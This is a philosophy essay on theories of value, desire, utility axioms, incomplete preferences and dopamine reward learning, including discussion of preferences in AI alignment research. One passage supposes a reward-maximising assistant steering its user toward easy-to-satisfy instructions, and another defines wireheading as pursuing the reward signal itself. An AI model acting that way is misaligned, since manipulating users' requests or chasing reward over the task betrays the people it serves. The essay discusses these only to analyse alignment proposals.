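In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains as most of us do, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation on a Tuesday over a much milder one on the Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, knows that the pain will be his, and will hate it when it comes. Parfit says that the man's preference is irrational because the day on which a pain falls is no reason to mind it less.

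A follower of Lewis might reply that anyone who fully imagined agony would inevitably want to avoid it. That is probably true of human beings, but Parfit can accept it. He thinks the man would have a reason to avoid agony even if imagining it gave him no desire to, and the desire-based theory gives the right answer only if no such person exists.

Sharon Street accepts the conclusion that Parfit finds absurd. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she argues that such examples seem convincing because they leave out so much about the people in them. If we picture an ordinary man, we suspect he is confused or will be horrified on Monday night. To be fully consistent, he would have to have thought about his coming Tuesdays and still not mind, and nothing else he cares about could give him a reason to mind. Street thinks such a creature would be so unlike us that we should no longer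 be confident that it was making a mistake.

This is a fair point about the Tuesday case, but it is harder to accept about agony. Street could say that being in agony includes wanting it to stop, so even this man has a reason to end it once it starts. But he needs a reason beforehand, while he can still prevent it. If she says his later desire gives him one, she has to explain why a desire he doesn't yet have should count when he doesn't now care whether it will be satisfied.

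Smith answers each case differently. The requirement that basic desires be general counts against the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, because he treats two equally bad pains differently because of the day. Parfit could ask why the day of a pain is an arbitrary difference if whose pain it is isn't, since most of us think it reasonable to care more about our own pain than a stranger's. If the day is arbitrary because it gives no reason to care less, the requirement already relies on a judgment about reasons. Smith therefore needs a purely formal test of arbitrariness, and he no longer thinks that his 1994 account of criticism succeeded.

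In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith is willing to accept Parfit's claim that "we always have a reason to want to avoid being in agony", but he objects to Parfit's view that being a reason is a basic relation that nobody can define. He argues that a reason for a belief is plausibly just evidence that the belief is true. Borrowing from Judith Jarvis Thomson, he then says that a desire is correct when its object is desirable, as a belief is correct when it is true. He concludes that a reason for a desire is evidence that its object is desirable.

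How agony feels could be evidence that avoiding it is desirable. If what is desirable is what all fully rational people would want, Smith can agree with Parfit about the reason to avoid agony and still explain that reason by desires. But he would have to deny that Parfit's man is fully rational. Because Smith requires all fully rational people to converge in what they want, avoiding future agony wouldn't be desirable for anyone if even one fully rational person didn't mind it.

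### Desires formed by deprivation

Parfit's examples involve people who probably never existed. A more practical objection concerns people who want little because they have little. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls preferences like the fox's adaptive, because they adjust to what is possible without the person noticing, unlike the desires of someone who deliberately trains herself to want less.

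The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have lived with poverty or subordination for a long time often scale down their desires to what seems feasible and take pleasure in small mercies. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to think about it. If a thing is good only so far as people want it, then clean water was of little value to these women before the programme, and a government could improve their lives by persuading them to want even less.

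This defeats theories based on the desires people actually have. Lewis and Smith can reply that the women would have wanted clean water and enough food if they had fully imagined life with them. What happened after the programme seems to support this reply.

But some adaptive desires could still pass Lewis's test. A woman whose family has always told her that schooling is not for girls might fully imagine an education and still want not to want one. Lewis requires only imaginative acquaintance, so he would have to count her wish. He could exclude desires with a bad history, but he would then need to say which histories are bad. People can learn to be content with plain food because they are poor or because they had a good cookery teacher. If we exclude only the contentment that comes from poverty, on the grounds that poverty is bad for people, we are already relying on an idea of what is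 good, which the theory was meant to provide.

Smith can criticise the woman's desires without looking into their history. If she wants schooling for her sons because it would open up their lives, but doesn't want it for herself even though it would open up hers in the same way, her desires are not suitably general. This criticism doesn't apply to someone who wants as little for everyone else as for herself.

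### What there is reason to value

Fitting-attitude theories explain a thing's value by the attitudes it merits rather than the attitudes people would have toward it. On these theories, a thing is good if it is fitting to desire or approve of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses jokes as an illustration. On a fitting-attitude theory, a joke is funny if amusement at it is fitting, so everyone can laugh at a joke that doesn't merit it. If being funny just meant amusing normal people in standard conditions, those people could never be wrong to laugh in those conditions.

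Such a theory can explain what pleasure, beauty, friendship and knowledge have in common, since they may all merit some favourable attitude even if they share nothing else. It also allows value to depend on human nature. Rational wolves who lived alone, for example, would have no use for friendship, and it might not be fitting for them to want it.

On T. M. Scanlon's closely related "buck-passing" account, to be good is to have other properties that provide reasons to respond to a thing in certain ways. Suikkanen, in *Buck-Passing Accounts of Value*, gives the example of a holiday resort with a quiet hotel, clean beaches and warm weather. These are reasons to value the resort, and it seems pointless to add that we should also value it because it is good. The account is called "buck-passing" because it holds that these other properties, rather than goodness itself, provide the reasons.

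Scanlon also uses the account to argue against the idea that the only way to respond to value is to produce more of it. Someone who understands the value of friendship doesn't try to create as many friendships as possible. She has reasons to be loyal to the friends she has, and on Scanlon's account the value of friendship consists in there being reasons like these. Suikkanen replies that someone could reject the account and still agree about friendship, by holding that we should protect some kinds of value rather than maximise them.

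The account may also be circular. W. D. Ross objected in 1939 that to admire something is partly to think it good, so we can't explain goodness as what merits admiration. The same objection arises if, as Scheffler holds, valuing opera includes believing that it has worth. It is then uninformative to say that opera's worth consists in there being reason to value it. Kubala's example of a fan who values football while believing it worthless would help the buck-passer, because it suggests that valuing doesn't require the belief. David Wiggins accepts the circularity but thinks a circular account can still show how value and feeling are connected.

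Krister Bykvist imagines a world that contains happy egrets but nobody, past, present or future, who has beliefs. The egrets' happiness seems good, though nobody there could have a reason to value it. Suikkanen answers that we can consider that world from ours and find reason to prefer it to one in which the egrets are unhappy.

### The demon who wants admiration

Suppose a demon will torture you unless you admire him. He is cruel, petty and not at all admirable. But avoiding torture seems an excellent reason to admire him. If the admirable is whatever we have reason to admire, his threat makes him admirable. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem, because the threat seems to count in favour of admiring him without showing that he deserves it.

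Some defenders of fitting-attitude theories deny that the threat is a reason to admire the demon. They say it is only a reason to want to admire him, or to make yourself admire him, perhaps by hypnosis. They can support this by comparing admiration with belief. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that the Earth is flat, you have a reason to get yourself to believe it, but the offer is no evidence that the Earth is flat, and you can't believe it just for the money. Critics reply that the threat surely counts in favour of admiring the demon, since you would be much better off if you did, and a reason is supposed to be just a consideration that counts in favour of something.

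Parfit distinguished reasons that come from the object of an attitude from reasons that come from the benefits of having it. A resort's warm weather is a reason of the first kind to like the resort, and a prize for liking it is a reason of the second kind. If a demon threatens to torture you unless you admire a saucer of mud, his threat is a reason of the second kind, so it doesn't show that the mud is valuable. But if he orders you to admire him, his determination to torture you if you refuse is a fact about him, just as a saint's generosity is a fact about her, so the distinction doesn't separate his threat from her generosity.

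It isn't enough to require that the feature providing the reason to admire someone also be the one you admire them for. This would rule out the demon while still counting the saint as admirable, since you would be admiring her for her generosity but not him for his threat. But *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2004) considers a demon who insists that you admire him precisely for his determination to punish you. He meets the requirement and still isn't admirable.

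Thomson's account of correctness gives the right result in every version of the demon case. On her account, a reason to admire someone is evidence that he is admirable, and the demon's threat is not evidence that he is admirable, whatever he wants to be admired for. But buck-passers can't use this answer, because they want to explain what is admirable in terms of reasons, and Thomson's explanation runs the other way. Their best remaining option is probably to treat fittingness as a basic notion, distinct from whether an attitude would be useful or morally required. They could then still explain value by one kind of reason, but not by reasons in general.

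Lewis's account also faces a demon problem. If a demon will torture a man unless he desires a saucer of mud, the man will want to desire it, however well he has imagined the mud. Lewis could exclude this case by counting only the desires to desire that we would have for no further purpose. The man wants to desire the mud only to escape torture, so he doesn't value it in this narrower sense.

### Whether someone's deepest desires can be mistaken

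Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula, a tyrant whose basic aim is to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows the facts, has imagined the suffering in detail, and is glad to have this aim. If whatever a person desires is good for him to pursue, Caligula can be mistaken only about how to achieve his aim, for instance by choosing a poison that kills too quickly to cause much suffering.

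On Lewis's theory, the rest of us can truly say that cruelty is not a value, provided that "we" refers to people who would not want to want it. But if Caligula uses "we" to speak only for himself, he can truly say that cruelty is a value. Street would likewise say that Caligula has no reason to stop, because she thinks all reasons depend on what a person cares about, and nothing he cares about gives him one. Smith can say that Caligula is mistaken, because fully rational people would not converge on wanting others to suffer, but he still has to explain why Caligula's desires are open to criticism if they are as coherent as Gibbard supposes.

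Parfit and Scanlon can simply say that Caligula has reason not to want what he wants, and would even if everyone wanted it. For them, the fact that people want something, or find it rewarding, is at most evidence that it is good. The drawback is that they have to accept facts about reasons that they cannot explain by psychology.

The reporter's deepest desire might still be for money after she has imagined everything. If she has a normative commitment to her promise, she thinks the promise binds her even then. Parfit and Scanlon can allow that she may be right. For Lewis, whether she is right depends on how widely other people's dispositions differ from hers.

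## Utility and what it records

Decision theorists can leave open whether Caligula's aims are mistaken. They start from a person's preferences, whatever those are for, and ask whether they are consistent enough for one set of numbers to represent them. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known answer in the 1940s, when they proved that if someone's preferences satisfy four axioms, we can describe her as maximising the expected value of a utility function.

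### Building a utility function

The axioms cover preferences among gambles as well as among certain outcomes.

- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then, as *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* puts it, there is some gamble between A and C such that she is indifferent between the gamble and B.
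- Independence: her preference between two options stays the same if both come with the same chance of some third outcome.

Suppose Maria has a week's holiday. She ranks a sunny week in the mountains (A) first, a week at home (B) second, and a rainy week in the mountains (C) last. If she would rather stay at home than risk the weather, independence requires her to keep that preference after learning that, whatever she plans, there is a one in ten chance that her boss will cancel the holiday.

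To build her utility function, we give A the number 1 and C the number 0. We then ask what chance of sun would make her indifferent between going and staying. If she says 0.7, then B gets 0.7, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. She will go if the forecast gives an 80% chance of sun and stay at home if it gives 60%.

The numbers also apply to choices she hasn't yet faced. Suppose a week with her cousin (D) is as good to her as a 0.2 chance of A and a 0.8 chance of C, so D has a utility of 0.2. She should then be indifferent between staying at home and a gamble with a 0.625 chance of A and a 0.375 chance of D, since 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.2 is also 0.7. If she isn't, her preferences violate at least one of the axioms.

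We could equally well have started from other numbers. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 3, A becomes 13, B becomes 10 and C becomes 3. Maria's options still come out in the same order:

| Option | Expected utility | After multiplying by 10 and adding 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains, 80% chance of sun | 0.8 | 11 |
| Home | 0.7 | 10 |
| Mountains, 60% chance of sun | 0.6 | 9 |

The same holds for any positive multiplier and any added constant, so the zero and unit of a utility scale are as arbitrary as those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. The ratios between differences are not arbitrary, as the philosopher John Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*. On both of Maria's scales, the step from C up to B is seven-thirds of the step from B up to A.

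We gave staying at home a utility of 0.7 because of how Maria ranks it against the gambles, so the number isn't why she stays. If someone asks why she prefers it, she might mention her garden or the nuisance of packing, and the number adds nothing to these reasons. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, writes that "utility is not an object of desire" and warns that talk of maximising utility makes it sound like a special good that everyone wants.

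The axioms also do very little to restrict what people want. Hausman observes that someone who consistently sought pain and suffering could satisfy the basic axioms of utility theory. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even an "agent" that does nothing counts as maximising some utility function. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, we can explain the purchases with a function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else. The claim that someone maximises utility is therefore informative only if we limit which functions we consider.

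A utility function can cover whole histories, so it can assign a low number to breaking a promise, as it did when the programmer modelled the reporter. Her silence then maximises her utility, which means only that she ranks silence higher.

An absolute commitment is harder to fit in because it conflicts with continuity. Suppose the reporter's first choice is to keep her promise and have some extra money, her second is to keep it without the money, and her last is to break it. If she refuses every gamble that offers money at any risk of breaking her promise, then no gamble between the best and worst outcomes matches the middle one. Broome notes that some orderings of this kind, in which one consideration always takes priority over another, have no numerical representation. Few people are so strict in practice. The reporter probably goes out drinking with colleagues despite a small chance of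 letting the man's name slip. But she could reply that letting a name slip is a different outcome from selling it, and that she will accept no risk of selling it.

### Utility as welfare, goodness or strength of desire

The word "utility" makes it easy to read too much into the numbers. Broome (1991) points out in *Utility* that the word means usefulness in plain English, and quotes Jeremy Bentham, who used it for an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. Utility in Bentham's sense can be a reason for wanting something. A coat, for example, has utility because it keeps its owner warm.

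According to Broome, economists now use "utility" in two ways. When they add up people's utilities to judge a policy, they mean how well off each person is. When they explain what people buy, they mean a number that represents preferences. Moving between these uses makes it easy to assume that whatever a person prefers is better for her. Hausman gives the counterexample of Abigail, who may prefer that the Republicans win the Senate although she is rightly convinced that the result will make no difference to her interests.

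Even if people always preferred what was better for them, utility might not measure how much better it was. Suppose the goodness of a philosopher's day is the number of hours she spends on deep problems, and she can have either one hour for certain or an even chance of two hours or none. If utility measures her good, the two options must be equally good for her. But the certain hour may well be better, because a risk to her good may be bad for her. Broome uses the name "Bernoulli's Hypothesis" for the assumption that such risks are neutral, after Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have made it in 1738. The axioms don't require this assumption. If she prefers the certain hour, the second hour adds less to her utility than the first, even if both do her the same amount of good.

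The economist Kenneth Arrow made a similar point in 1951, writing that we could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale with its square and describe people as maximising the expected value of the new scale's square root. Their scale gives the more convenient description, but this doesn't give it any special ethical significance.

John Harsanyi, another economist, thought that utilities do express how much things matter to people. Broome thinks the word "utility" misled Harsanyi, but finds a better argument in his work. Suppose that staying at home is better for Maria than an even chance of sun or rain in the mountains. The possible loss from rain then counts for more than the possible gain from sun. If the size of a benefit is just how much it counts when we weigh it against others, the loss is larger than the gain, as her utilities imply. This argument is weak on its own, because the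 risk itself might make the trip worse for her.

Harsanyi proved a theorem that strengthens the case for treating utility as a measure of wellbeing. Broome's version assumes that what is better for each person satisfies the axioms, and that what is better overall does too. It also assumes that one alternative is better overall than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and that two alternatives are equally good overall if they are equally good for each person. It follows that we can represent overall goodness as the sum of individual utilities. The same utilities therefore determine how a chance of gain weighs against a chance of loss for one person, and how a gain to that person weighs against a loss to someone else. Broome thinks this makes it much more plausible that they measure wellbeing. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off,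 can still reject this measure, but they then have to propose another.

Broome states the theorem in terms of what is better rather than what anyone prefers. In *Goodness is reducible to betterness* (2009), he likewise recommends using utility theory to analyse the structure of betterness. The axioms can apply to "is better than" just as they apply to "Maria prefers", and a utility function can then represent goodness, whatever anyone wants. But someone must first work out which options are better, and assigning an option a higher number can't make it better.

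On another reading, utilities are strengths of desire. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, considers a simple theory on which any strengths of desire that fit a person's choices are correct. Since adding a constant to every utility changes no choice, the theory cannot determine how strongly anyone wants anything. Williams imagines Bob, who hates nearly everything and goes running because it is the least bad option, and Bob*, who loves nearly everything and goes running because he enjoys it most. They make the same choices, but Bob* surely wants to run more than Bob does. Williams concludes that felt pleasure and displeasure must also help determine how strong a desire is. Many economists would say that such comparisons between people make no sense, though it is hard to believe that the two men do not differ.

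Hausman avoids these readings by asking what preferences must be like for economists to use them as they do. He concludes that they are total subjective comparative evaluations, meaning rankings that cover everything the person considers relevant to her choice, as she understands the options. Preferences can't be choices, because choices also depend on beliefs. In an example Hausman takes from Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio and wrongly believes it is closed. Erik Angner objects in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economics does not need an explicit definition of preference. Hausman replies that the definition helps economists understand what they are already doing, without requiring them to explain how people form their rankings.

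Amartya Sen thinks a commitment can lead someone to act against her preferences. On Hausman's definition, however, the reporter's ranking takes both her promise and the bonus into account, so she cannot deliberately keep silent while preferring overall to name the man. The definition lets economists treat people who keep promises as maximising utility, but only because "maximising utility" no longer implies that they are trying to get anything for themselves.

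### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences do not adequately represent human values. Their subject is AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values. They call preference a thin concept because it conveys only that one option is in some way better than another. Thick concepts, such as honesty, beauty and health, describe a thing as well as evaluating it.

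The difference matters when we try to predict what someone would want in a new situation. Suppose two friends both choose a short comedy over a long thriller, one because he likes comedies and the other because he has a train to catch. If they next have to choose between a long comedy and a short thriller, they will probably choose differently. We could predict this from their reasons, but not from a record of their first choice.

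The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose work Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on, argues that people value things in different ways and not just to different degrees. Someone may love a friend, respect a stranger and find a hammer useful. A ranking could place the friend above the hammer, but it would not show that the person loves the friend and uses the hammer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model human decisions in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. The reporter first evaluates her options under several separate concepts. Silence ranks higher on honesty and the source's safety, while naming him ranks higher on money. She then commensurates these evaluations, that is, combines them into one ranking as far as she can. She might decide how much money would justify breaking her word, or she might rule out any option that breaks a promise and consider money only among the rest.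 Finally, she decides by acting on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete.

A reporter who would break her word for a million and one who would not break it for any amount might both turn down this publisher's bonus. The model distinguishes them at the second stage, whereas a utility function fitted only to this choice would be the same for both. They would choose differently if the bonus were large enough, but the model also represents how each reached her decision.

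Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a utility function with honesty, safety and money as separate, weighted inputs assumes that people can always trade their values off against one another, and leaves out their reasons for the trade-offs. They also doubt that values are simple enough to serve as inputs. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act made it easier. This point shows only that the inputs would be hard to compute. The assumption about trade-offs is a more serious problem because it depends on the completeness axiom.

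Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that people go through all three stages every time, since habit can take over from earlier deliberation. They also acknowledge that decisions alone may reveal too little about the concepts behind them. They suggest that language models, which seem to learn roughly how people use words such as "helpful", could supply some of the missing information.

### Two careers and a pay rise

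Whether the completeness axiom holds depends on what preferences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that if preferences are choices or dispositions to choose, completeness holds automatically so long as a person has to choose. But if preferences are judgments about which option is better, someone might have no preference between two options and yet not be indifferent.

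The philosopher Ruth Chang defends an argument of this kind, usually called the small-improvement argument. Imagine a graduate who can become an accountant or a carpenter. She has learned all she can about both careers and doesn't prefer either. The accountancy firm then raises its offer by £500 a year. She prefers the new offer to the old one, but she still doesn't prefer it to carpentry.

If she had been indifferent at the start, the two careers would have had the same utility, say 5. The pay rise would have lifted accountancy to slightly more than 5, and she would now prefer it to carpentry. Since she doesn't, she wasn't indifferent. She didn't prefer one career to the other either, so her preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap.

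A defender of completeness might say that the graduate has a preference but doesn't know what it is. That could be true if the right choice depends on facts she lacks, such as how her back will hold up. But she could know both jobs well and still be unable to rank them, and it would be odd to insist that she had already made the judgment without noticing. A better reply is that her preference is vague, so it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that she ranks accountancy higher. On this view, there could be a sharp ranking in principle, but we still don't have one set of numbers that represents her as she is.

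Chang draws a conclusion about value as well as preference. She thinks two careers can be on a par, meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Others hold that the careers are incommensurable, because no common scale measures both the security of one and the craftsmanship of the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between a democratic country where she is likely to be poor and a prosperous one without political freedom. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

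We can still represent the graduate's preferences with numbers if we give each option more than one. Suppose we score accountancy 6 for pay and 4 for satisfaction, accountancy with the pay rise 7 and 4, and carpentry 4 and 6. We count her as preferring one option to another if and only if it scores at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one. She then prefers accountancy with the rise to accountancy without it, but has no preference between carpentry and either version of accountancy.

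Hausman agrees that nobody's preferences are complete, and treats the completeness axiom as an idealisation. It may be close enough to the truth when, for example, someone buying a car has narrowed the choice to a few models she knows well. This is a reasonable defence of the axiom in economics, but it doesn't show that people with incomplete preferences are irrational.

### Money pumps

A money-pump argument tries to show that anyone who violates an axiom can be exploited. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little each time to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C. She then has C again, but less money.

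The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave a money-pump argument for completeness in 2022. The graduate example illustrates the basic idea if, this time, the graduate has already accepted the accountancy job with the extra £500.

1. Someone offers to exchange her job for the place in carpentry. She doesn't prefer the job she has, so she may accept, and she does.
2. Someone then offers to exchange carpentry for accountancy without the extra £500. She doesn't prefer carpentry to that either, so she accepts again.
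3. She now has the accountancy job at the lower salary, which she likes less than the job she started with.

If she had been indifferent between carpentry and the better-paid job, she would have preferred carpentry to the worse-paid one and refused the second exchange. Unlike the stamp collector, she had no positive reason to make either exchange. The objection to her preferences is that they allow her to lose £500 a year for nothing.

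According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that she can avoid the loss without completing her preferences. She only needs to refuse anything she likes less than an option she previously turned down. She gave up the better-paid accountancy job in the first exchange, so she refuses the worse-paid one in the second and remains a carpenter. Petersen, also in 2023, turned this idea into a formal rule for making choices over time and argued that agents who follow it are invulnerable to money pumps.

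Gustafsson's argument relies on decision-tree separability, which implies that the rational choice now depends only on the options still ahead. Thornley's rule conflicts with this principle. Suppose the graduate's brother also has a place in carpentry and has the same preferences, but never had a better offer. Under the rule, he may accept the worse-paid accountancy job and she may not, although they face the same choice. A supporter of the principle will ask why an offer she can no longer accept should make any difference.

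One answer is that the graduate wants to avoid ending up with less than she could have had, which requires remembering what she gave up. Past events seem to matter in other choices too. Most people think the reporter's past promise bears on what she should do now. A supporter of separability could make the promise part of the outcome, by describing the outcome as "naming a man to whom she gave her word". But the graduate could equally describe her outcome as "taking the lower salary after giving up the higher one", and say that she prefers carpentry to that.

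The pump therefore shows that someone with gaps in her preferences needs a memory or a plan, not that she has to fill the gaps. Thornley was asking whether advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms, and took no position on whether rationality requires them to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and deny that rationality requires completeness. They say that many decision theorists ask only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the gaps can be filled in at least one consistent way. The graduate passes this test, since she could consistently rank carpentry above both versions of accountancy, or below both. The stamp collector fails it, because any complete ranking would have to drop one of her preferences. Losing completeness also weakens the rest of Gustafsson's case, since he uses it to argue for the other three axioms.

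Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think gaps in preferences could even be useful in an AI system. An assistant that maximises its total reward for carrying out its user's instructions has an incentive to steer the user towards instructions that are easy to satisfy. They suggest giving the assistant complete preferences about how to carry out any fixed series of instructions, but no preferences between different series. It would still try to do each task well, but would have no reliable tendency to influence which tasks it received. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into systems on a large scale.

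### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Much alignment research nevertheless uses preferences to represent values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% based values on principles. The researchers also judged that 87% used some form of utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly.

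To find the papers, Smart and colleagues chose four influential works on alignment and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citation count and discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two co-authors read each remaining paper and answered a set of questions about it, such as whether it defined value and whether it treated values as fixed or changing.

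Three of the four starting papers are about training systems on human preferences or feedback, so papers that cite them are especially likely to use preferences. The survey also stops in 2024. The 82% is therefore good evidence about an influential body of work, but not about all alignment research, especially research in 2026.

The readers also disagreed often. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the rates they list for 15 questions average about 70%. Readers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper used preferences or principles, and 75.1% of the time on whether it defined value. For the question about defining value, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22. The 79% figure is therefore less secure than the 82% figure. Readers agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treated values as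 fixed or changing, whether it recognised one basic value or several, and whether its account of values was thin or thick, so the survey's percentages on those questions deserve little weight.

A researcher can use preferences as evidence of values without equating the two. Smart and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that anyone who trains a model on preferences is committed to believing, among other things, that values are individual, unchanging and reducible to a single scale. Ouyang and colleagues, whose paper is one of the survey's starting papers, say that their method aligns a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

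Preferences are good evidence only if people have them for the relevant reasons. Suppose a company asks someone to compare two answers from a chatbot, and she picks the one that flatters her. If the company records only her choice, it can't tell whether she found that answer more honest or just more pleasant to read.

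## Reward in the brain

Neuroscientists can look in the brain for differences that don't show up in a record of choices, but they use the word "reward" for several things that usually occur together. Suppose a man tries a new café and enjoys the coffee. A signal in his brain makes him more likely to go back, and the next morning he walks twenty minutes out of his way for another cup. People might call the enjoyment, the signal or the second cup a reward.

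In reinforcement learning, only the signal is reward. The enjoyment is a feeling, and the second cup is a goal. A signal can also drive learning without anyone noticing it. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of sugar and fat in the gut, which send reward signals to parts of the brain beneath the cortex. If these signals are pleasures, as the post argues, they are unconscious. In *The Pursuit of Value*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx says he thinks it empirically implausible that pleasure is the brain's reward signal.

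### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to receive an electric current in their brains. They implanted electrodes in 15 rats and put each in a box with a lever that switched on a weak current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain, spent between 75% and 92% of their time pressing the lever. One rat pressed it more than 7,500 times in 12 hours, but almost stopped when the experimenters turned off the current.

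The result was a problem for the theory that animals act only to reduce needs such as hunger and thirst, because the current satisfied no need. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield cite it among the findings that turned psychologists against that theory. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day with two levers, one that delivered food and one that delivered stimulation. Some pressed for stimulation so much that they starved.

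Olds and Milner's experiment shows only that the current made rats press again and that they pursued it, not that they enjoyed it. Many people nevertheless concluded that Olds and Milner had found the brain's pleasure centres. These rats are also the original example of wireheading, which means acting to produce the reward signal itself instead of what the signal normally indicates.

### Temporal-difference learning

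Temporal-difference learning is a method by which an agent learns how much reward to expect from each state. It corrects its estimate whenever events turn out better or worse than it expected:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here V(s) is the agent's estimate for the state it is leaving, r is the reward it receives on the way to the next state, and V(s′) is its estimate for that next state. δ is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the agent moves its estimate in response. Versions that discount later rewards multiply V(s′) by a number slightly below 1.

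*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. Suppose the cheese gives a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the mouse expects no further reward after the cheese, so V(s′) is 0.

| Trial | Estimate before | Prediction error | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
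| 3 | 0.75 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875 |

As the estimate approaches 1, the cheese surprises the mouse less, so the mouse learns less on each trial. If the sound plays on the fourth trial but no cheese follows, the error is −0.875 and the estimate falls to 0.4375.

The mouse can also learn from a change in its own predictions. Suppose after the third trial a light starts to come on before the sound. No cheese arrives between the two, but the mouse moves from the light, which has an estimate of 0, to the sound, which has an estimate of 0.875. The error is therefore 0.875, and the estimate for the light rises to 0.4375 before the mouse has eaten anything on that trial. An agent can thus learn that an early step is worth taking even if the benefit comes much later.

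### Dopamine as a prediction error

Some midbrain neurons release dopamine, a chemical that influences other neurons. The activity of these dopamine neurons looks a lot like δ. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes an experiment that the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and colleagues published in 1992. Monkeys faced two levers and got apple juice if they pressed the left one when a light blinked. In early trials, the monkeys pressed both levers erratically, and their dopamine neurons fired in a burst when the juice came. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the burst came when the light blinked instead.

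Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained this pattern in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). A trained monkey doesn't know when the light will come on, so when it does, the monkey suddenly expects more juice. The juice then arrives as predicted, so the monkey learns nothing new from it. They also reported trials in which a trained monkey saw a cue but got no juice.

| Event | Prediction error | Dopamine neurons |
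|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | Positive at the juice | Burst at the juice |
| Cue, then juice, after training | Positive at the cue, about zero at the juice | Burst at the cue, no change at the juice |
| Cue, then no juice, after training | Positive at the cue, negative when the juice is due | Burst at the cue, then a drop below the usual rate |

The drop is especially good evidence for the theory because neurons that responded only to juice would not react when none came, and neurons that responded to any surprise would fire faster.

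These recordings show that dopamine activity accompanies prediction errors, but not that it causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested this in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*. They taught rats that a cue predicted sugar water, then added a second cue. Rats normally learn little about the second cue because they already expect the sugar water, so there is no error to learn from. But when the researchers activated dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue, as if the delivery had been better than expected.

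Amo and colleagues (2022), in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, found that as mice learned to associate a smell with water, the dopamine response shifted gradually from the time of the water back towards the time of the smell. Temporal-difference learning predicts this shift because it updates the estimate of future reward at each moment using the estimate at the next.

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong et al., 2022) challenged the theory that dopamine signals prediction error. Jeong and colleagues gave mice sugar water at random times. Since the mice could never predict it, the prediction error should not have grown, but the dopamine response increased with experience. Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine helps an animal work out what caused a reward after receiving it.

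Qian and colleagues (2025) tested both theories in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. After mice had learned that a smell predicted water, the researchers gave them extra water between trials. The dopamine response to the smell fell if the extra water came without warning, but not if another smell came before it. Temporal-difference learning can explain this if the mice also form expectations about the time between trials, but Jeong and colleagues' model can't. This favours the prediction-error theory, although its defenders have a lot of room to fit the results because they can choose which states to attribute to the mice.

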